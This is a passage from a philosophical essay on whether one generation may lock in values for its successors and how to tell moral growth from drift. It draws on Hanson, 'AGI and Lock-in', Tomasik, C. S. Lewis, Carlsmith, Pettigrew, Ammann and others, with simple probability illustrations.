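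Hanson does have preferences about the future. When Mowshowitz presses him, he says that a vast uniform expanse would disappoint him and that he hopes for many complex parts interacting. He also told The Trajectory that humanity is losing its ability to adapt, and that a more adaptive successor will probably replace the present world order unless people change course. In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, he hopes that market competition between artificial minds will keep their cultures adaptive. He worries that people could prevent this by loving the machines so much that they protect them from markets, or by fearing them so much that they pass laws tying them to human culture. He would like people to see machines as neither sacred nor satanic, so that competition can decide which values survive. That is also an attempt to influence the future, though he would choose the process and leave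 the resulting values open. One reader asks why humans should want AI cultures to be more adaptive, when the obvious way for them to adapt would be to cut us out.

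## Whether one generation may fix values for those after it

Hanson doubts that anyone could hold values in place for long without a world government. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could make this feasible. It defines AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. With AGI, people could build an institution that pursued almost any goal for millions and perhaps trillions of years, though that doesn't mean they would or should.

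### How an institution could keep its values

The rules founders write down don't cover situations that nobody foresaw. With AGI, founders could store a mind to judge new cases, either a copy of a human brain running on a computer or an artificial mind designed for the job. A religious order could keep a digital copy of its founder and ask it, ten thousand years later, whether some new practice was reverent.

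Digital storage can preserve such a mind exactly. A simple method is to store three copies of every bit, compare them regularly and correct any copy that differs from the other two. If each copy has a chance p of flipping between checks, the chance that at least two of the three flip is about 3p². With p at one in a million, that is 3 in a trillion. With five copies, the chance that at least three flip is about 10p³, or 1 in 10¹⁷. If the copies are far apart, only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate act could destroy them all.

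The institution also needs staff who stay loyal. Human officials want safety and status as well as whatever the founders wanted. Designers might give artificial minds fewer competing desires, test them in simulated emergencies and read their thoughts. All of this assumes a solution to the alignment problem, which is how to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. *AGI and Lock-in* describes that problem as unsolved.

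Even a loyal mind has to learn new facts, and learning might change its values, as it does in people. For each important decision, the institution could start a fresh copy of the original mind and tell it only what it needed to know. It could also brief several copies differently and let them argue. Systems doing routine work could regularly return to a tested state.

Voting among copies of a mind would correct most random errors. Suppose each copy has a 10 percent chance of having drifted on some question. A majority of three copies would then be wrong 2.8 percent of the time, and a majority of eleven only 0.03 percent. This works only if the copies drift independently, because if one persuasive argument moves them all the same way, eleven votes are no better than one. A cautious institution could therefore keep its minds away from such arguments, and in the extreme case stop all progress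 in philosophy. It could also halt technology, but it might then never leave Earth and would be destroyed when Earth is.

Finally, the institution has to survive its enemies. If it started with unchallenged military and economic power, it could produce far more loyal artificial minds than anyone else and have the resources to watch everybody. It would have to stop others from building weapons of mass destruction, founding a rival institution or leaving to settle space beyond its reach. It could still fall to an alien civilisation that was already stronger when they met, and it would eventually run out of usable energy.

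Values might also settle without any such plan. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests this could happen if people stopped dying of old age, technology stopped advancing, and machines pursued every goal equally well, so that no set of values outcompeted the rest.

If careful inquiry reliably leads to the same moral conclusions, though, institutions that kept inquiring would end up with similar values wherever they started. Institutions could keep different values only by refusing to pursue some questions, so anyone who wanted to preserve a moral mistake for a million years would also have to keep people from discovering it.

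### Why preservation may fail

Brian Tomasik's *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?* gives reasons on both sides. An agent that cares about a goal has a strong reason to keep caring about it. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, imagines an arsonist who alters a book-loving agent so that it enjoys burning books. The altered agent would destroy the books it used to love, so the original would go to great lengths to avoid the change. People already protect some of their goals with marriage vows and company charters. Digital minds could also copy themselves exactly and return to an earlier state of mind, which people can't do.

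Tomasik also compares values to a golf ball that rolls about at random until it falls into a hole and stays there. Suppose a civilisation has a 1 in 1,000 chance each century of locking in its values. If it can never escape, the chance that it has done so is 63 percent after 1,000 centuries and over 99.99 percent after 10,000. If it can escape, with chance q per century against a chance p of locking in, the share of time it spends locked in over the long run is

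$$\frac{p}{p+q}$$

which is half if the two chances are equal and 91 percent if escape is ten times less likely. Tomasik accepts that the ball may never find the hole, and that something may knock it out again.

He first doubts that an advanced civilisation would have a single list of goals that anyone could store and protect. It may resemble an economy or an ecosystem, with many parts pursuing their own ends. A world government could try to force one set of goals on every part. Totalitarian states have tried this and succeeded briefly, and a digital government might do better because it could edit rebellious impulses out of its subjects' code. But minds that are easy to edit also change easily. Human brains evolve slowly, which helps explain why some values appear in every culture. Machines could make values drift faster unless people made a determined effort to preserve them.

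Self-improvement adds another risk. In a remark that Tomasik quotes, Yudkowsky says that a mind that rewrites itself a billion times is bound to go wrong unless it can prove each change correct. If every rewrite has an independent chance ε of corrupting its goals, they survive N rewrites with probability

$$(1-\varepsilon)^N \approx e^{-\varepsilon N}$$

| Chance of corruption per rewrite | Chance that the goals survive a billion rewrites |
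|---|---|
| 1 in a million | Practically zero |
| 1 in a billion | 37 percent |
| 1 in a trillion | 99.9 percent |

Tomasik doubts that anyone could supply such proofs for systems that learn in ways people can barely interpret. Competition would also push their makers to improve them quickly and check them less. An institution like the one *AGI and Lock-in* describes could keep consulting the stored original to keep errors from building up, but the original would have to understand what it was judging. Tomasik has the same worry about keeping a human adviser. Voters already struggle to understand the politics of one planet, and a galaxy-wide network of very fast minds would be far harder to understand.

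Ownership might also slow drift. Paul Christiano suggests that people who own machines could keep their share of the world's wealth, because machines may adopt their owners' values more fully than children or employees do. Tomasik answers that such shares would stay constant only on average. If a family that owns 1 percent of the world stakes everything on five fair double-or-nothing bets in a row, its average share is still 1 percent, but it has a 31 in 32 chance of ending up with nothing. Christiano agrees that actual shares could vary widely.

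Tomasik leans towards thinking that values are hard to preserve. If they are ever preserved, he expects them to have drifted so far by then that they may be almost completely alien to us. He imagines a small mammal 50 million years ago that notices tails have been getting longer and predicts that they will always keep doing so. Present hopes that compassion will keep widening may be no better founded. The comparison is weaker for preserving values than for predicting them, because the mammal could not store a mind or check it for errors. Tomasik also quotes Hanson's reply that even well-protected values would lose ground to competitors. Whether values can be preserved may therefore depend mostly on whether a single power controls the future.

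### Generations that remake what they inherit

Some people object to preserving values even if it can be done. The blogger nostalgebraist argues that it would betray human values, in an essay summarised and criticised by McKenzie (2024), in *Being against involuntary death and being open to change are compatible*. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Every generation has died and left the world to its successors, who include pupils and protégés as well as biological children.
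2. Those successors changed what they inherited in ways that the dead could neither foresee nor control.
3. Human values have always existed as part of this process.
4. So a generation that refuses to hand over control is not preserving human values. It is ending the process that gave rise to them.

Nostalgebraist traces the fear of AI to the hope of abolishing death. On this view, people who expect to live forever never have to accept that the future belongs to somebody else, and Nostalgebraist accuses them of wanting to "strangle posterity".

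Nostalgebraist thinks that handing over the world is itself part of what humans value. Values would then be like a folk song that every singer alters a little, and keeping one perfect recording while banning all other performances would destroy the tradition. This view differs from the "value deathism" that Nesov criticises, in which people persuade themselves that drift is good because they can't stop it.

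McKenzie disputes the history. Many past societies, including ancient Egypt and medieval Christendom, didn't believe death was the end. He finds old writers such as Francis Bacon and Benjamin Franklin easy to relate to, and doubts that people from the past would feel permanently out of place today once they had time to adjust. Earlier generations would also almost certainly have fought any plan to let all humans, including their own children, die and be replaced by machines.

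The point about the afterlife fails, because a farmer who expects to go to heaven still expects to leave the farm to his children. The point about machines is stronger, because handing the world to one's children is no precedent for ending the human line, unless "children" already includes machines, as it does for Hanson.

McKenzie replies that opposing involuntary death doesn't mean opposing change. People often change their minds, as many have about gay marriage and civil rights. Some old people may be rigid in their views because their brains have aged, and medicine might one day treat that.

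People who lived longer might explore more, because they would have more time to use what they learned. But in the earlier model of an agent that explores and then repeats its best experience, an agent that lived four times as long would try only twice as many things, so it would spend half as large a share of its life exploring. In a world that didn't change, a very long-lived generation might settle its opinions early and keep them for thousands of years.

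McKenzie shows that long life and openness can go together. Nostalgebraist's worry about control remains, because a ruler who never dies may never retire, however willing she is to hear new arguments. But she could live forever and still give up power after ten years, so the objection applies to permanent rule, not long life.

The argument also overlooks that most generations tried hard to pass on their values, and their children changed them anyway. Nostalgebraist can't fault people today for trying to do the same, though an attempt that could not fail would be new. The long history of generational change also doesn't show that its results will be good. Few people would let it continue because it was traditional if it were about to produce a civilisation of torturers.

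### C. S. Lewis on power over later people

The novelist and literary scholar C. S. Lewis (1944), in *The Abolition of Man*, objected to controlling later generations for nearly the opposite reason. He wanted inherited morality to continue. He called it the Tao, and he believed that it was objectively binding and that cultures everywhere had broadly recognised it. People could reform it, but only from within. What he feared was a generation that saw morality as one more part of nature to engineer. His argument has five steps:

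1. Whenever humanity gains power over nature, some people gain power over others.
2. This also holds across time, so earlier generations gain power over later ones.
3. If one age could make its descendants whatever it pleased, they would be weaker than their ancestors, however wonderful their machines, because those ancestors would have settled in advance how they used them.
4. Within that age, a small group would do the choosing. Lewis calls its members the Conditioners.
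5. The Conditioners regard morality as something they manufacture, so it can't guide them, and they have only their impulses left.

Heidelblog's *C. S. Lewis* (2023) reprints an example of the first two steps. With contraception, the living can deny future people existence. If they use it for selective breeding, they can also decide what the people who are born will be like, without asking them. Lex Christianorum (2010), a blog on natural law, quotes a line saying that humanity's power to remake itself means "the power of some men to make other men what they please".

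Democracy would not make much difference to the fourth step. If 8 billion people voted on values for the 10²⁷ future lives in Newberry's estimate, each voter would in effect be choosing for more than 10¹⁷ people.

Lewis has no objection to ordinary moral education. He imagines a Roman father who teaches his son that it is sweet and fitting to die for one's country. If the father believes this, he is like a grown bird teaching a young one to fly, but if he merely finds it useful for his son to believe it, he is like a poultry-keeper, who raises birds for purposes they know nothing about.

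For the fifth step, Lewis appeals to history. In a passage that the website Lewisiana reproduces, he doubts that anyone who stepped outside traditional morality and gained power has ever used that power benevolently. This is hard to test, because if a ruler acts kindly, Lewis can say that she never really left the Tao. Also, plenty of rulers who professed traditional morality were cruel.

Lewis and nostalgebraist would disagree about some attempts to preserve values. Suppose sincere teachers handed on the same moral code for a million years. Lewis might compare this to old birds teaching young birds to fly, while nostalgebraist would say that no new generation, in any sense that mattered, had appeared in that time.

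### What remains without moral realism

In *On the abolition of man*, Carlsmith first considers what follows if Lewis is right that morality is objective. Conditioners who denied this might do terrible things. Even if they acted well, they would see themselves as imposing their wishes on people, whereas teachers who believed in an objective morality would see themselves as helping pupils recognise a standard that bound them both. Carlsmith leans against moral realism but isn't certain, and he wants civilisation to remain able to notice moral truths if they exist.

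Lewis holds that if there are no objective values, which he calls the Tao, then all influence over later people's values is tyranny. Carlsmith answers that an unwelcome consequence is no evidence that moral realism is true. If rulers really are tyrants without the Tao, pretending to believe in it won't free anyone. Lewis's argument would also condemn too much. In his example, a Roman father teaches his son that it is good to die for his country. If there were no objective truth about this, the father would only be expressing his own preferences, and the argument would make him a tyrant, along with every teacher, friend and artist who changed what someone cared about.

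Carlsmith also rejects Lewis's claim that Conditioners would have only impulse to guide them. Lewis asks how duty could help them decide whether to keep the idea of duty. Carlsmith imagines someone who could make herself stop loving joy and start loving cruelty. She can refuse because the change would lead her to create a cruel world, and she doesn't want a cruel world. She is using her current values to judge a change to them. People do the same whenever they resist a temptation they expect to regret, and they don't have to believe that their values are objectively true to do it.

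Carlsmith's answer to the third step depends on what freedom is. Suppose he can create either Alice, who wants paperclips, or Bob, who loves joy, and will then give the new person a powerful machine. He creates Bob because he knows that Bob will use the machine to make joy. Bob can still think for as long as he likes, and nobody will stop him if he decides to make paperclips. Carlsmith compares this to learning that some powerful being created you because you would pursue the goals you now have. You could still quit your job tomorrow. This is compatibilism, the view that people can be free even though their choices have causes. Someone who rejects it may say that Bob isn't free, but would have to say the same of a person whose values came from chance and natural selection.

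This shows that Bob is not a slave merely because somebody chose his values, but not that every such choice is acceptable. Carlsmith gives the example of a dictator who fills the future with happy, loyal copies of himself. The dictator alters nobody's existing values, and his copies are glad to be alive, but this future still looks like tyranny.

Changing someone who already exists needs a stronger justification. Carlsmith imagines a Nazi about to kill five children. The only way to stop him is to shoot him with a dart containing a drug that will make him permanently kind, a change he would never agree to. Carlsmith thinks it is permissible to shoot. The murder he is about to commit justifies it, not simply the fact that his values differ from ours. It would be wrong to use the same dart on a peaceful neighbour who stacks boxes of paperclips in her garden. Carlsmith applies the same distinction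 to AI training. If any of the systems it alters are moral patients, changing them to prevent violence may be acceptable, but changing them into ideal servants is harder to justify.

Lewis's complaint about unequal power doesn't depend on moral realism. People in the future can't vote on what happens now, bargain over it or take revenge for it, and if lock-in worked they couldn't undo it either. A person can object to this because she thinks people should have a say in the rules they live under, even if she doesn't think this is an objective truth. But without moral realism she can't claim, as Lewis could, that a generation that doesn't care about this has missed a moral fact.

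Moral realism also provides less justification for control than Lewis supposed. Carlsmith points out that even if there were true values, it would not follow that anyone may forcibly rewire people to accept them.

### Reasons to trust later views

If later generations are likely to understand morality better, fixing values now would lose that improvement. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, calls moral views "future-proof ethics" if people could still respect them after further moral progress. He notes that people who just followed the norms and intuitions of their time often endorsed things that now seem insane.

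His best candidate applies a few principles consistently and gives priority to the greatest good of the greatest number. It counts every being that can feel pleasure or suffer, which could include animals and some AI systems. He would use it for questions such as where to donate, while keeping personal rules against deceiving people and breaking promises.

There are several reasons to give later views more credit than earlier ones. Later people know more facts, and people stop executing others for witchcraft once they no longer believe in it. They have also seen how earlier ideas turned out, as people after 1945 had seen the results of Nazism. Changes in moral opinion don't look entirely random, because rights have spread to more groups of people over the past few centuries. Greater wealth may also make it easier to act well.

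A devout Christian from 1400 who saw modern sexual morality would think it the result of a long decline. Someone who uses her ethics to show that the past was worse, and then uses that progress to support her ethics, also risks arguing in a circle. Moral concern has narrowed in some ways as well as widened. Ancestors, ghosts and sacred animals once had claims on people that few now recognise. In the case of ghosts, this may just be the correction of a factual mistake, but someone could stop caring about the wishes of her dead grandparents without learning any new fact about them.

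Suppose that in the far future all babies grow in artificial wombs. Parents raise several babies for three months, choose the one with the best temperament and painlessly kill the rest. Someone who always deferred to later views would have to conclude that these parents understood something we missed. To conclude instead that they were wrong, she would need a way to tell which later views deserve her trust.

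The choice also depends on how likely people are to get worse. Suppose the founders of a society could fix their present values and get a future worth 6 by the standard they would accept on reflection. If they leave values open, the future will be worth 9 if its people improve and 2 if they decline. With q as the chance of improvement, leaving values open is better when

$$9q + 2(1-q) > 6$$

which means that q must be above 4/7, or about 57 percent. Now suppose the founders could protect a few basic safeguards that kept the bad outcome from falling below 5. They would then do better to leave everything else open if the chance of improvement was above 25 percent. The scores are invented, but they show why someone with little faith in moral progress might still fix only a few things.

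### A child and a constitution

Parents can't avoid influencing their children's values. Carlsmith imagines a parent who wonders whether to teach her child to share. Perhaps the child is at heart a follower of Ayn Rand, the novelist who praised selfishness, and would despise sharing after enough thought. But a young child may not be anything at heart yet. Carlsmith describes children as partly clay, and thinks this is true of adults to a lesser degree. So the parent can't rely on a rule of influencing people only in ways they would already endorse.

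Suppose a parent could give her child a pill that made the child support her political party for life. No argument or experience could change that support, and the child's own children would inherit it. Most people would think this wrong, even if they voted for the same party. Lewis's distinction between birds and poultry doesn't explain why, because the parent may sincerely believe in her party and want her child to know the truth. The pill is wrong because it removes the child's ability to find out that her mother was mistaken. Ordinary teaching leaves this ability intact, and good teaching strengthens it.

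What the parent fixes also matters. A pill that permanently prevented a child from enjoying torture would trouble people much less, though it would also limit who she could become. So the case doesn't support a rule against ever fixing anything.

Founders who write a constitution that nobody may amend are in a similar position, though they are choosing for people they will never meet. Founders who ban slavery for ever could be just as confident as founders who protect it for ever, so confidence can't be what gives the first group the right to bind its descendants. The blog (Roughly) Daily quotes Immanuel Kant's view that a person may briefly postpone his own enlightenment, but that to renounce it for posterity "is to injure and trample on the rights of mankind". Kant was writing about churchmen who wanted to swear loyalty to an unalterable creed.

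The ban on slavery is easier to defend on the ground that it protects later people's ability to govern their own lives. Clauses that guarantee free speech or regular elections also protect this ability. Germany's Basic Law forbids amendments that would abolish its principles of human dignity and democracy, but most of it can be changed. *AGI and Lock-in* lists democratic decision-making among the things an institution could preserve, and suggests that some kinds of stability may be crucial for liberal democracy to survive in the long run.

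Procedures can go out of date too. Founders who permanently fixed "one person, one vote" might not have considered digital people who could copy themselves a million times before an election, so later citizens would need some way to change the rule. But if they could change anything, a majority could abolish voting, and their grandchildren would be as tightly bound as if the founders had done it. Every generation can keep the power to amend the constitution only if none has the power to end amendment.

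Citizens can also ignore an old constitution or overthrow the government that enforces it. They couldn't do either under the institution that *AGI and Lock-in* describes, with its incorruptible records and loyal guards, so an unamendable clause that seems harmless could do much more damage there.

### Declining to choose

Someone who wants to preserve human values can reply that refusing to choose values for later generations still shapes those generations. A child whose parent teaches her nothing about kindness will learn about it from advertisers and schoolmates instead. If a country's founders write no rule for choosing leaders, a general with enough soldiers may decide who leads.

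Carlsmith argues that if one group of people declines to influence the values of the far future, either other people will influence them or natural selection and chance will. Other people have no special right to do so. Nature has no aims that could make it a tyrant, but it also produced smallpox and parasitic wasps. Carlsmith adds that humans are part of nature, so their deliberate choices don't interrupt a process that would otherwise be pure.

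This is a good answer to anyone who thinks she can avoid responsibility by not intervening. But it doesn't justify fixing values permanently, because some kinds of influence are much easier to reverse than others. For example, planting forests and poisoning the soil both shape descendants' lives, but only planting forests leaves them free to choose between trees and fields.

The reply is stronger if standing aside could itself lead to lock-in. Hanson predicts that unrestrained selection will eventually produce descendants who care only about having more descendants. If he is right, there might be nobody left who wanted to restore other values, and the outcome would be as permanent as a dictator's plan. People who oppose lock-in because it takes choices away from later generations would then have a reason to restrain selection, and so to fix some values themselves.

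Carlsmith wants humanity to become much wiser before it makes any irrevocable choice. He quotes Yudkowsky's remark about creating artificial minds that matter morally, "I'm not ready to be a father". But one impatient group could settle the matter for everyone else, so someone would have to protect the waiting period. Coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's plan to act on what humanity would want if it knew more, also requires someone to run the process and keep others from interfering. Anyone with enough power to protect the waiting period might also have enough to make it permanent.

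## Telling moral growth from drift

Carlsmith wants humanity to become wiser before it makes any irrevocable choice. But people whose values have changed usually think they have become wiser, whatever caused the change. Richard Pettigrew's *Autonomy for Changing Selves* (2021) describes a man who is firmly opposed to adopting a child. His government secretly manipulates him with subliminal messages and emotional blackmail until he adopts. He comes to love the child, and when he learns what the government did, he is glad.

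Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed that such influence is acceptable if the person approves of it once he knows how it worked. The influence on the man passes this test, but only because it changed his values. Pettigrew has looked for a better test. Asking the man beforehand doesn't work either, because he doesn't now endorse the values he would have as a parent, and that would be equally true if he later adopted freely. Asking which values he would like to have doesn't help, because that wish would change as well.

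If approval before and approval after are both poor guides, what remains is the way the change came about. On a procedural view, the content of values may change without limit as long as each step happens in the right way. A demanding version accepts a step only if it meets four conditions:

1. The people who change have reasons for changing that they can state and examine.
2. They understand at least as much afterwards as they did before.
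3. Nobody manipulates them.
4. They can object while the change is under way, and can slow it, stop it or turn back.

Requiring that moral growth happen for reasons rules out changes caused by a head injury or a drug. It also rules out the change Hanson expects in the long run, in which music lovers dwindle because other people have more descendants, not because anyone changes their mind.

If moral growth requires understanding, change through forgetting does not count as growth. In *Remaining True to Ourselves*, Franklin-Hall (2024) discusses people with dementia, who may no longer understand things that used to matter to them, and asks whether those who make decisions for them should still consider their former values. A society can lose understanding in a similar way, for example if it stops caring about a free press because nobody alive remembers censorship.

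The ban on manipulation is needed in addition to the demand for reasons because a skilled propagandist can mislead people using only true statements. The requirement that people still be able to object rules out changes they agree to after honest argument but can't undo, such as adding a permanently calming drug to the water supply after a fair vote. Dead ancestors can't object, so across generations this condition protects only those alive at the time.

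### Ammann's account of legitimate change

Nora Ammann (2023) argues in *Premise one*, part of her series "The Value Change Problem", that human values are malleable. She describes three kinds of change. Anna replaces a value when she decides that animals matter morally and stops eating meat. Bob, who already values courage, comes to value compassion too. Clara used to think honesty meant not saying false things, and now thinks it also forbids misleading people with true statements.

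Changes in a person's values count as real only if the person could have developed different values instead. A child who hates violence might become a pacifist, or might conclude that only a strong state can keep the peace. If the child had been bound to become a pacifist, growing up would only have revealed a value the child already had.

Ammann relies mainly on the fact that limited minds keep meeting things they have never thought about. Better contraception, for example, changed attitudes to sex, marriage and women's rights. To have already held those later attitudes in some hidden form, people would have needed an idea of everything they would ever come to judge.

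An opponent could say that fundamental values stay fixed and only the means change. Someone who wants a yellow box because he thinks it contains chocolates loses interest when he finds it empty, though he likes chocolate as much as ever. Similarly, a man who learns to love poetry may have found a new source of pleasure. Ammann answers that anyone can explain away any change by supposing a deeper value behind it, and that knowing the man wants pleasure doesn't help predict whether he will take to jazz.

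That is a good answer to vague talk of pleasure, but it is weaker against Yudkowsky, whose standard already includes the arguments that would change people's minds. He could say that Clara's fuller idea of honesty was part of what she meant from the start. But if she could reasonably have refined her idea of honesty in several directions, her starting values don't determine which direction is right.

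To separate legitimate from illegitimate change, Ammann compares three people who come to love jazz. The first finds it boring but suspects he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening and going to concerts until he enjoys it. The second joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. The third watches whatever videos a recommendation system offers and becomes obsessed with jazz.

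All three end up with the same love of jazz, so any moral difference must come from how they got there. Ammann thinks the difference depends on how much a person directs the process and can still correct it. The first listener could have stopped at any time, while the cult undermined its member's ability to stop. The third case is unclear because nobody forced the viewer to watch, but the system serves a company's profits and may exploit compulsive habits.

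The first listener couldn't have said exactly what was good about jazz when he started. The philosopher Agnes Callard calls reasons like his "proleptic" because they rest on a value the person can't yet fully grasp. The demand for reasons has to allow for these, or it would rule out learning to appreciate anything new. But allowing them makes the condition harder to enforce, since a cult can also tell recruits that they will understand later. Unlike those recruits, the listener is free to quit if he never comes to understand.

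Ammann presents her account as a starting point and accepts that it would forbid pressing a button that instantly made everyone peaceful, even though the result might be excellent. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* applies the same distinction to AI systems, which should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones.

A legitimate change in values can also be for the worse. A lonely man might adopt a cruel ideology after several years of reading, even if he checks the arguments as well as he can and is free to stop at any time. On Ammann's account, this could be as legitimate as learning to love jazz. Moral growth requires improvement by some defensible standard. A fair process doesn't supply that standard and at most makes improvement more likely.

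### Averaging the values of one life

Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, deals with a different part of the problem, which is how to choose when the choice will change what you value. He treats a person as a group of successive selves, each of which makes decisions for the whole group while it exists. The present self should use its own beliefs about the facts, but it should average what the different selves value:

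$$U(a) = \alpha_1 U_{\text{past}}(a) + \alpha_2 U_{\text{present}}(a) + \alpha_3 U_{\text{future}}(a)$$

Here a is an option and the weights α add up to 1. One of his examples is Aneri, who can become a police officer or a conservation officer. Police work would frustrate her as she is now, but she knows that people tend to take on their workplace's values and that she would probably come to like the conformity of the job. The scores and weights below are invented.

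| Self | Weight | Police | Conservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past | 0.2 | 1 | 6 |
| Present | 0.4 | 3 | 8 |
| Future, after taking that job | 0.4 | 9 | 8 |
| Weighted average | | 5.0 | 7.6 |

The two scores in the "future" row come from different possible people, the Aneri who joined the police and the Aneri who didn't. With these weights, she should choose conservation. If she ignores her past self and gives her present self a weight of 0.1 and her future self 0.9, joining the police scores higher, 8.4 to 8.0.

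Pettigrew thinks it would be a mistake to count only the future self, because that gives too little weight to what the person values now. It would also reward her for becoming easy to please, like the programmer in Yudkowsky's example whose machine makes them love iron. Pettigrew finds few rational limits on how much weight each self gets, but he suggests giving more to selves closely connected to the present self through shared memories and beliefs, shared values, or sacrifices that one made and another benefits from.

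Pettigrew argues that past values should count for something, though some philosophers disagree. In his example, Roshni's late grandmother worked long hours to pay for Roshni's mother's schooling and later gave up her hobbies to teach Roshni. She wanted Roshni to go to university. Roshni is unsure whether to go, and it seems reasonable for her to let her grandmother's wish tip the balance. Pettigrew thinks a person can owe similar consideration to her own past selves. He argues that anyone who has justly benefited from certain kinds of sacrifice must give some weight to the preferences of whoever made it.

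### From a life to a line of descent

Pettigrew states this principle for groups as well as individuals, so it could apply to generations. Open for Debate's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), a short piece on the same ideas, says that societies also face the problem when they think about shaping humanity's far future. Generations take turns holding power, like the selves in a life. Pettigrew imagines a group in which only one member at a time can make decisions, and thinks whoever holds the power must consider the others' preferences.

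This gives distant descendants some reason to respect what we valued, if we made sacrifices for them. It also limits what we can demand of them. Pettigrew says that helping someone in order to put them in your debt is an investment, not a sacrifice, so they have no obligation to respect your preferences. Founders who built a great civilisation to secure their descendants' obedience would lose their claim for the same reason.

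The weights are harder to set across generations. If 10,000 generations count equally, the present one gets 0.01 percent of the weight and its values hardly matter. If each generation counts 5 percent less than the one before, the present one gets 5 percent, the first fifty together get 92 percent, and all later generations share the remaining 8 percent, however many there are. Both schemes average the generations' values, but they could lead to opposite policies. The second gives alien successors almost no say in decisions that may determine their whole lives, though closeness seems a natural reason to prefer it.

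Averaging also needs a common scale, so Pettigrew has to compare how strongly different selves value things. Some philosophers think this is impossible even within one life, and we would have less basis for comparing humans with alien successors. The formula doesn't determine whether a paperclip maximiser belongs to the group whose values we should average.

Another difficulty is how to describe the options. Pettigrew shows that his rule can recommend adopting a child under a rough description of the outcomes and recommend against it under a more detailed one. He proposes that the description include everything that any past, present or possible future self would care about. A prospective parent can at least attempt this, but nobody today could list what matters to beings whose concerns are incomprehensible to us.

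The values of a lineage can also change without any member changing their mind, because old members die and new ones arrive with different values. A newly created mind has no earlier values to be manipulated out of, so the four conditions have to cover the decision to create it as well as any later attempt to persuade it. Its makers would need reasons that others could examine, and it would need the chance to object once it existed.

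### Following the decisions that led to a strange future

The two imagined futures from the opening section, one run by displacing machines and the other by humans who have become galaxy-beings, come from *on seeing the difference between profound and meaningless radically alien futures*, whose author posts on the forum LessWrong as kh. The essay applies the procedural view to a case where the end point is too strange to judge at a glance. Its argument goes roughly like this:

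1. A person doesn't have immediate access to what she would truly prefer, so her first reaction to a video of the far future is a poor guide.
2. To judge a thoughtfully developed world, she might need to go through its decisions in order, learning the context, hearing the arguments and becoming clever enough to follow them.
3. If she spent a million years on this, she might see much more value there than she did at first.
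4. If she did her thinking in isolation, she would probably still find that world poor compared with what it could have been.
5. She would think the same of worlds built by other versions of herself who had reflected separately, and they would think the same of hers.
6. Even so, from where we stand now, we should expect a human future that goes well to contain a great deal of worth that we can't yet recognise, and an alien future to contain mostly nonsense.

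As an example of disagreement between separate versions of a person, kh describes a child who could become a mathematician, a philosopher, an engineer or a composer. Each adult might think the other paths would have been much worse. They could disagree even if they fully understood those paths, since the mathematician could know a good deal about music and still be glad she didn't devote her life to it.

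Kh allows the outside observer to conclude that the galaxy-beings' world has gone badly wrong, even if a version of herself lives there, helped to shape it, and loves it. The essay does not defend relativism, and it denies that she must defer to the inhabitants or that every series of reasonable-looking steps leads somewhere good.

The essay suggests that people should grow up together rather than in isolation. Most people already decide what to value partly by talking with others, so a judge who reflected alone for a million years would have developed in an odd way for a human. This makes her verdict less authoritative, but if she joined the others, she could come to agree with them simply because she had become more like them.

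### An argument or a preference for one's own?

If groups that reflect separately end up looking down on one another's values, we need more reason for confidence in the human future than Kh gives. Kh says we should trust our own developing judgement mainly because it will get things right, or more right than the alternatives would. A thoughtful alien could write the same sentence about its own species, as a pebble sorter could have written *Value is Fragile*. If "right" means right by a standard independent of both species, the essay needs evidence that our judgement tracks that standard better than the alien's does, and it offers none.

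If "right" means right by the standard we would reach on reflection, there may be no single standard of that kind. Suppose a woman could reflect in 100 separate ways. Each resulting version of her gives 100 points to the future she would have built, 20 to the future any other version would have built, and 1 to an alien future. The average score of a human future among all these versions is

$$\frac{100 + 99 \times 20}{100} = 20.8$$

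so human futures still do far better than the alien one. But if each version gave the others' futures 1 point, the average would be about 2, and slightly more than half of that would come from one version's approval of her own work. The alien future would have its own satisfied builders too. Kh's conclusion therefore depends on how much the separate versions would still have in common.

We have some reason to expect common ground. Kh points out that a modern species typically shares more with its ancestors at a given time than with other species of that time that had already branched off. Each version might also recognise the human projects that survived in the others' worlds. But a small difference in how values combine can still matter a great deal.

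They also don't show that the line must be biological. Kh would like humans to keep growing more capable and, at least for a long time, would allow artificial minds more capable than individual humans only if they were smarter versions of individual humans. But if taking part in our shared judgement is what counts, other artificial minds that learned from us and argued with us might qualify too, as Hanson would point out.

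Preferring one's own lineage is not necessarily irrational. Someone may want very much to have a family without caring much whether the universe contains a person like her who has one. Kh thinks that judging whole worlds from outside encourages this detached attitude and makes people forget how much they care. This is a fair warning to a parent or scientist who feels indifferent to the far future only because they are viewing it from outside. But it gives someone like Shiller, who thinks a good life counts equally whoever lives it, no reason to prefer their own lineage.

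### Fair steps to a future the founders would hate

Imagine founders who prize privacy of thought above almost everything. Their children invent an implant that lets couples share feelings, and that either partner can switch off. Couples who use it understand each other better, and after years of open debate most people try it. Later generations extend it to families and then to whole towns. After a thousand years, nobody has a private thought. Anyone may disconnect, but no one wants to, and the founders would abhor how they live.

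Every step meets the four conditions, so the result seems acceptable on the procedural view. Similarly, each generation of parents can approve of their own children even if the first parents would reject their eventual descendants.

A defender could reply that the founders are reacting to a video, and that they might come to agree if they followed the decisions in order. But to understand shared thought properly, a founder might have to try the implant, and the implant might be what changes her mind. If she refuses it, her descendants can say that she never understood, but if she accepts it, her approval is little better evidence than theirs. Kh's advice to try relevant experiences has this problem whenever an experience changes the values of the person who has it.

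Another reply is that the founders may value honest thinking even more than privacy, and so accept the outcome with regret. For such founders the change isn't drift, because they endorse it on reflection. Founders who put privacy first would still reject it. So a change can be legitimate at every step and still be value drift, because legitimacy depends on how each step happened, while drift depends on what people who held the earlier values would accept.

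The defender might instead claim that fair steps usually improve values, even if some don't. Suppose the steps are equally large, and each independently has a 60 percent chance of being an improvement by some fixed standard. After 100 steps, there is about a 97 percent chance that values are better than at the start. If the chance per step is 51 percent, this falls to about 54 percent, and if it is below 50 percent, a long chain will probably make values worse. Long chains are therefore safe only if honest reasoning tends to improve values, and people can measure that tendency only by a standard that stays the same throughout. The calculation also assumes that no single step is disastrous.

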